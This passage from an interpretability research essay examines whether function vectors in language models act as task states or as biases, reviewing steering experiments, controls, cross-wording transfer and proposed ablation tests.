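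To score an edit, the researchers measured how much it raised the correct answer's margin, which is its log-probability minus that of another answer from the same set. They averaged this rise and divided it by the average rise from a reference edit, which copies the correct prompt's last-token activations into the scrambled run at every remaining layer. The reference edit raised the margin by 2.64 in Llama and 4.41 in Qwen, which multiplies the odds of the correct answer over the other answer by about 14 and 82, respectively.

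| Edit to the scrambled prompt | Llama, Spanish | Qwen, past tense |
|---|---|---|
| Correct activations at every remaining layer | 100% | 100% |
| Function vector, full length | 82% | 54% |
| Function vector, natural length | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Correct activation at one layer | −1.5% | 1.4% |
| Prompt's own natural change, lengthened to match | −10% | 61% |
| Average natural change, lengthened to match | 9% | 61% |
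| Another task's function vector, same length | −3% | 67% |
| Random direction, same length | −32% | 18% |

Both predictions failed. Copying in the true activation at one layer had almost no effect, and the function vector at its natural length had almost none either.

The size of the drop is also consistent with an effect proportional to vector length. In that case, the vectors at natural length would keep about 3.2% and 0.7% of the reference effect, and both measurements agree with these values within their uncertainty. If later layers used a vector as a task signal, it should already have most of its effect at the size the model normally gives it. These vectors instead behave like a perturbation that must be very large to change the answer.

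In Llama, only the Spanish vector worked, and the matched-norm controls did little or made things worse, so the vector's length alone doesn't explain the result. In Qwen, three of the four controls, including a vector for a different task, did at least as well as the past-tense vector. A vector can therefore steer a model successfully without being specific to its task.

One of the controls tests the direction of the change that a correct prompt causes at one layer. Copying in the correct activation at that layer adds the same change at its natural length, so the table has results for this direction at two lengths. In Qwen, the direction works only when it is far longer than its natural length. In Llama, it works at neither length, so the Spanish vector can't be an exaggerated version of that change.

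Shan used similar controls when transferring "the number before" to letters. In the one successful combination, adding the correct difference moved the model 55% of the way from one operation's answer to the other's, measured by the log-probability margin. A difference of the same length for the wrong operation moved it 29% of the way, and random directions about 3%. So roughly half of the effect didn't depend on having the right operation.

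### What a failure at one token and one layer can show

These tests are harder to pass than they first appear because of where Shih and colleagues added their vectors. The Llama vector comes from the average output of one attention head and the Qwen vector from three. All four heads are in later blocks than the one where the vector is added, so at that point in a correct prompt, the model has not yet written their outputs. Copying the correct activation there leaves out the contribution that the vector is made of, and when the heads run later, they still read from scrambled demonstrations.

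The steering vector is the heads' average output multiplied by a coefficient, which makes it 10 times as large as that output in Llama and 15 times as large in Qwen. These ratios are still far from natural, but less extreme than 26 and 77. Copying the activation in just after the heads have run would be a fairer test of the state reading.

The edits also change only the last token of the prompt, while the model may spread its task information over many tokens. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) gives evidence of this. Replacing the activation at any single token and layer never transferred a task, even though probes identified the task with 100% accuracy at the demonstration tokens. Replacing the activations at all the demonstration tokens at once, about 30% of the way through the network, transferred the task 96% of the time between tasks with compatible answer formats. Replacing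 only the demonstrations' output tokens worked 94% of the time, and replacing only their inputs never worked. Transfer was much less successful across all 56 pairs of tasks, averaging 16.7%.

A task state spread over the demonstrations would explain why the correct activation failed at one token. This explanation defends the idea that the model has a task state somewhere, but not the claim that the function vector, which Shih and colleagues added at one token, is that state.

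Each task and layer was also chosen because steering worked well there. Each model was tested with only one task, one layer and one strength, so any of these choices could explain why the vector was specific in Llama but not in Qwen. Because a bias acts at every token, the results also don't directly show what the corresponding bias change would do.

### Subtracting the vector and changing the labels

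If the model quickly turned the added vector into a task state of its own, the original vector would no longer be necessary. Shih and colleagues tested this by adding a function vector at its usual layer and subtracting it later, leaving in place whatever the blocks in between had computed. They tested 14 vectors from four language tasks, seven in Qwen and seven in Llama. Early subtraction removed the task-specific effect in all 14 cases. Much of the effect survived only when they waited to subtract until blocks 22–24 of Qwen's 28 or blocks 18–25 of Llama's 32. By those depths, comparison vectors also affected the answers.

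This is evidence against an early conversion into a self-sustaining state. It doesn't decide between the two readings, because a bias stays in the residual stream for all later blocks to read, and a task state could too. Subtraction also overshoots if the blocks in between have already cancelled part of the vector. For example, if they have cancelled a tenth of the Spanish vector, subtracting the whole vector leaves a push of length 2.0 in the opposite direction, 2.6 times the natural change.

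In the relabelling test, the prompt assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels. Let g₀ be the vector's effect on the margin of label 0 over label 1 when label 0 stands for the correct answer, and g₁ its effect on the same margin when label 1 does. The researchers separated two components:

S = (g₀ − g₁)/2 and T = (g₀ + g₁)/2

S is positive if the vector helps whichever label is correct. T measures a preference for one label regardless of its meaning.

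| | S | T | Mapping followed without steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | −0.32 | −1.09 | 93% |
| Llama | −0.25 | 0.23 | 70% |

In Qwen these averages give g₀ ≈ −1.41 and g₁ ≈ −0.78, so the vectors favoured label 1 under both assignments. S stayed negative when the researchers kept only the pairs that the model solved under both assignments.

The vectors are therefore not a general signal for "the correct answer". The consequences for the state reading are less clear, because a model in a "translate to Spanish" state might well become worse at choosing an arbitrary label, which is a different task from writing the translation. The remaining preference for a literal label fits Yang and colleagues' finding that a trained vector's direction depends on the task's answer words.

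Adding the function vectors only after the last block had almost no effect: 6% of the reference in Llama and −3% in Qwen. Shih and colleagues don't rely on this result because a numerical check in the same set of experiments fell outside its tolerance, but that check concerned the length of a control vector, not this edit. The result makes it unlikely that these vectors work only by raising the scores of the right words, so on any plausible bias reading, the vector must act through later layers.

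### Twelve tasks in eight wordings

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Mohammed Suhail Nadaf tested far more tasks and models. The twelve tasks included antonyms, plurals, capitals and spelling words backwards. Nadaf wrote eight prompts for each task, such as "The opposite of {X} is" and "antonym({X}) =" for antonyms. The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B.

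For each wording, the vector is the mean last-token activation on prompts with five demonstrations minus the mean on prompts with none. Nadaf tried it on new prompts without demonstrations, both in the same wording and in each of the other seven. Each task has 56 ordered pairs of wordings, for a total of 4,032 across tasks and models. The table shows accuracy for the base version of Llama.

| Task | No help | Five demonstrations | Vector, same wording | Vector, other wordings |
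|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 46% | 76% | 74% | 74% |
| Plurals | 45% | 88% | 85% | 89% |
| Past tense | 50% | 96% | 89% | 79% |
| English to Spanish | 56% | 86% | 83% | 66% |
| Capitals | 8% | 84% | 67% | 63% |
| Object colours | 3% | 49% | 36% | 37% |

Most vectors lost little accuracy when tested with a new wording. Whether the two wordings shared a style, such as both being questions, made no measurable difference. Vectors that worked well in their own wording usually worked well in the others, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93.

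These vectors were also much closer to natural scale than those of Shih and colleagues. A coefficient of 1 adds exactly the average change that demonstrations cause, and Nadaf mainly tried coefficients from 0.5 to 5. Adding demonstrations probably changes the activation more than unscrambling them does, so the two natural scales aren't directly comparable. The published accuracies are for the best layer and coefficient. Accuracy at a coefficient of 1 would be a natural-scale test on 72 combinations of task and model.

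Every test prompt already makes its task clear, which weakens Nadaf's case that transfer between wordings is a sign the vectors capture an abstract instruction. Llama can infer from "The capital of France is" that it should give a capital. Its 8% score without a vector or demonstrations probably reflects the form of its replies more than missing knowledge, since five demonstrations raise it to 84% and the scoring only accepts a capital within the first five tokens. A vector that made the model answer immediately and briefly would also transfer between these wordings. It should work across tasks too, but Nadaf compared wordings only within each task.

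Larger format changes give a different result. *Causality ≠ Invariance* reports that function vectors for the same concept are nearly orthogonal when one comes from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. In one example, the researchers gave Llama-3.1-70B three antonym pairs, two English-French translations and the word "salty", and added an antonym vector. They compared function vectors with "concept vectors", which are built from heads that respond consistently to a concept across formats.

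| Prompts used to build the vector | Function vector raises most | Concept vector raises most |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet", by 56 points | "sweet", by 49 points |
| French, open-ended | "su", by 31 points | "sweet", by 54 points |
| English, multiple-choice | an opening bracket, by 53 points | "sweet", by 35 points |

The French function vector pushed the model towards French antonyms, such as "sucré" (which begins with the token "su"), and the multiple-choice vector pushed it towards the punctuation of a multiple-choice answer. Across seven concepts and four models, function vectors had larger effects than concept vectors within their own format, but these effects often disappeared in other formats. Concept vectors had weaker but more consistent effects, and did very little on prompts without examples.

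A function vector mixes the relation with the language and layout of the prompts it came from. This fits the bias reading, because a fine-tune on French antonyms would also favour French words. It fits the state reading only if the state is less abstract, such as "answer with a French antonym" instead of "antonym".

### Steering where the logit lens finds no answer

Nadaf's vectors worked in 10 combinations of task and model where the logit lens couldn't find the answer. Among these, the gap in base Llama was widest for capitals. Steering reached 88% with the best wording (the 67% in the table is the average over all eight wordings), while in the unsteered model the lens ranked the right capital among its top ten tokens at most 5.6% of the time. Nadaf concludes that function vectors encode "computational instructions" for later layers to carry out, rather than answers.

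At the last layer, the lens gives the model's own next-token prediction. Unsteered Llama rarely names the capital in this test, so a low lens score there mostly reflects that. The readings from the steered model are more relevant, and for capitals in base Llama they reached at most 7.8%. If they include the last layer, as the unsteered readings do, the token Nadaf looked for was rarely among the steered model's ten most likely next tokens. Yet the model wrote the capital within five tokens. Either it wrote something else first, or Nadaf checked for another form of the word, such as one without a leading space. Either would produce a gap without any hidden instruction.

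The other evidence that the vectors encode instructions fits both readings. Nadaf found that the vectors decode to unrelated words and work best in early layers. Yang and colleagues found that vectors trained for early layers also decode to unrelated words, and any bias in the middle of a network affects the output through the layers after it. The link between steering success and the model's accuracy without steering also fits both readings, since a small fine-tune is easier when the model can nearly do the task already.

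That link has exceptions. The base version of Mistral gave the right antonym 2% of the time on a bare prompt and 74% with the vector. It reached 68% with five demonstrations, so it already had the ability, and accuracy on a bare prompt was a poor measure of it. For object colours, base Gemma scored 9% on a bare prompt, 12% with demonstrations and 52% with the vector. The vector's score is about four times the score with demonstrations, which would be odd if the vector only recreated the state that demonstrations produce. But the steered score is inflated because it is the best result over many layers and coefficients, and the score with demonstrations was not selected this way.

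"Computational instruction" is a reasonable description of a vector that selects a procedure in the weights. But a bias change can also select a procedure, so the description doesn't show whether the model produces the same instruction on its own.

### Seven tests and what each reading predicts

The table sets these results beside three tests that could tell more.

| Test | State reading predicts | Bias reading predicts | Results so far |
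|---|---|---|---|
| Vector at natural scale, or true activation copied in | Most of the effect remains | The effect may almost vanish | Run in two settings: almost no effect, which counts against the state reading at those sites |
| Random and other-task vectors of equal length | Little effect | Any result | Run: little effect in Llama, large effect in Qwen. Both readings allow the Llama result |
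| Remapped labels | The effect follows the meaning, if the task still applies | The effect may stay with the literal label | Run in two models: it did not follow the meaning. Both readings allow this |
| New wordings | The effect transfers | The effect transfers if the prompts are similar | Run: good transfer between wordings, which both readings allow, but often poor transfer between formats |
| Removing the direction while the model does the task unaided | Accuracy falls on this task and not on others | Accuracy may not change | Not run by Shih and colleagues, Nadaf or Shan |
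| Trained bias with the same number of parameters | The averaged vector passes tests that the trained one may fail | The trained bias does at least as well throughout | Run for accuracy: the trained vector won, which both readings allow. The other comparisons remain open |
| Same training on scrambled labels | Much worse than with true labels | Nearly as good if the vector memorises, worse if it selects a procedure | Nadaf ran it for probes, not for steering vectors |

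Removing the direction has the best chance of producing strong evidence for the state reading. Adding a vector shows what the model can be made to do, while removing it from an ordinary run shows whether the model relies on it. With p as the vector scaled to length one, a researcher would give the model normal demonstrations and replace h by

h − (p·h − m)p

where m is the average of p·h over prompts for other tasks. Subtracting m preserves whatever all the prompts share in that direction. If Spanish translation then failed while antonyms and past tense still worked, and removing other directions had no such effect, the bias reading would have to treat it as a coincidence. For refusal, Nadaf cites work by Arditi and colleagues showing that a single direction mediates the behaviour, so tests of this kind are practical.

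A negative result would mean less, because a steering vector can match the state only imprecisely. If its cosine similarity with the true state direction is 0.1, the edit can remove at most 1% of the state's squared length. The model could then translate as before, even though it has a task state and the vector partly overlaps with it.

Yang and colleagues have already compared a function vector with a trained baseline, a vector with the same number of entries, and the trained vector was more than twice as accurate. High accuracy therefore can't show that there is anything special about an averaged vector. A researcher could next run both vectors through the other tests in the table, and could also limit the trained vector to the length of the natural change. If the trained vector still worked, the function vector's failure at that length would come from its direction. The cosine similarity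 between the trained vector and the natural change would then show whether training had produced the direction the model itself uses. To complete the comparison, the researcher could train a vector that is added at every token, which makes it exactly a bias.

The scrambled-label baseline adapts Hewitt and Liang's control task for probes. Nadaf trained small neural networks to read answers from the unsteered model's activations, and trained a twin of each on randomly reassigned answers. On object colours, the real networks had the right colour in their top ten 82% to 88% of the time, but the twins scored 88% to 99% on their own random answers, because there are so few colours that listing the common ones is enough to score well. After correction for the twins' scores, the networks could read the answer in five of the ten cases where the logit lens had failed.

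To test a steering vector, a researcher would shuffle the Spanish translations of 100 English words and train a vector on the shuffled pairs, using the same layer, token positions and number of steps as for the real pairs. Storing one particular shuffle takes log₂(100!) ≈ 525 bits, and a vector for Llama-3.1-8B can hold 65,536 bits, so capacity alone wouldn't prevent memorisation. If the vector learned the shuffled pairs as easily as the real ones, its accuracy on the training words would not be evidence that the model could already translate.

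Testing both vectors on new words would then separate memorisation from selection. The vector trained on shuffled pairs can make Spanish words more likely in general, but it provides no rule for translating unseen words. If the vector trained on true pairs did better, the improvement would have to come from a procedure in the weights. That result would be consistent with both readings, because a bias can select a procedure without matching the model's own signal for it.

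A similar baseline for averaged vectors is the average over prompts with scrambled demonstrations. It would contain the layout and the kind of answer, but not the correct pairing, so subtracting it from the average over correct prompts leaves what the pairing contributes. Shih and colleagues' average natural change is this difference, measured on the whole activation at the steering layer. When lengthened to match the function vector, it had 61% of the reference effect in Qwen and 9% in Llama, where the uncertainty range includes zero.
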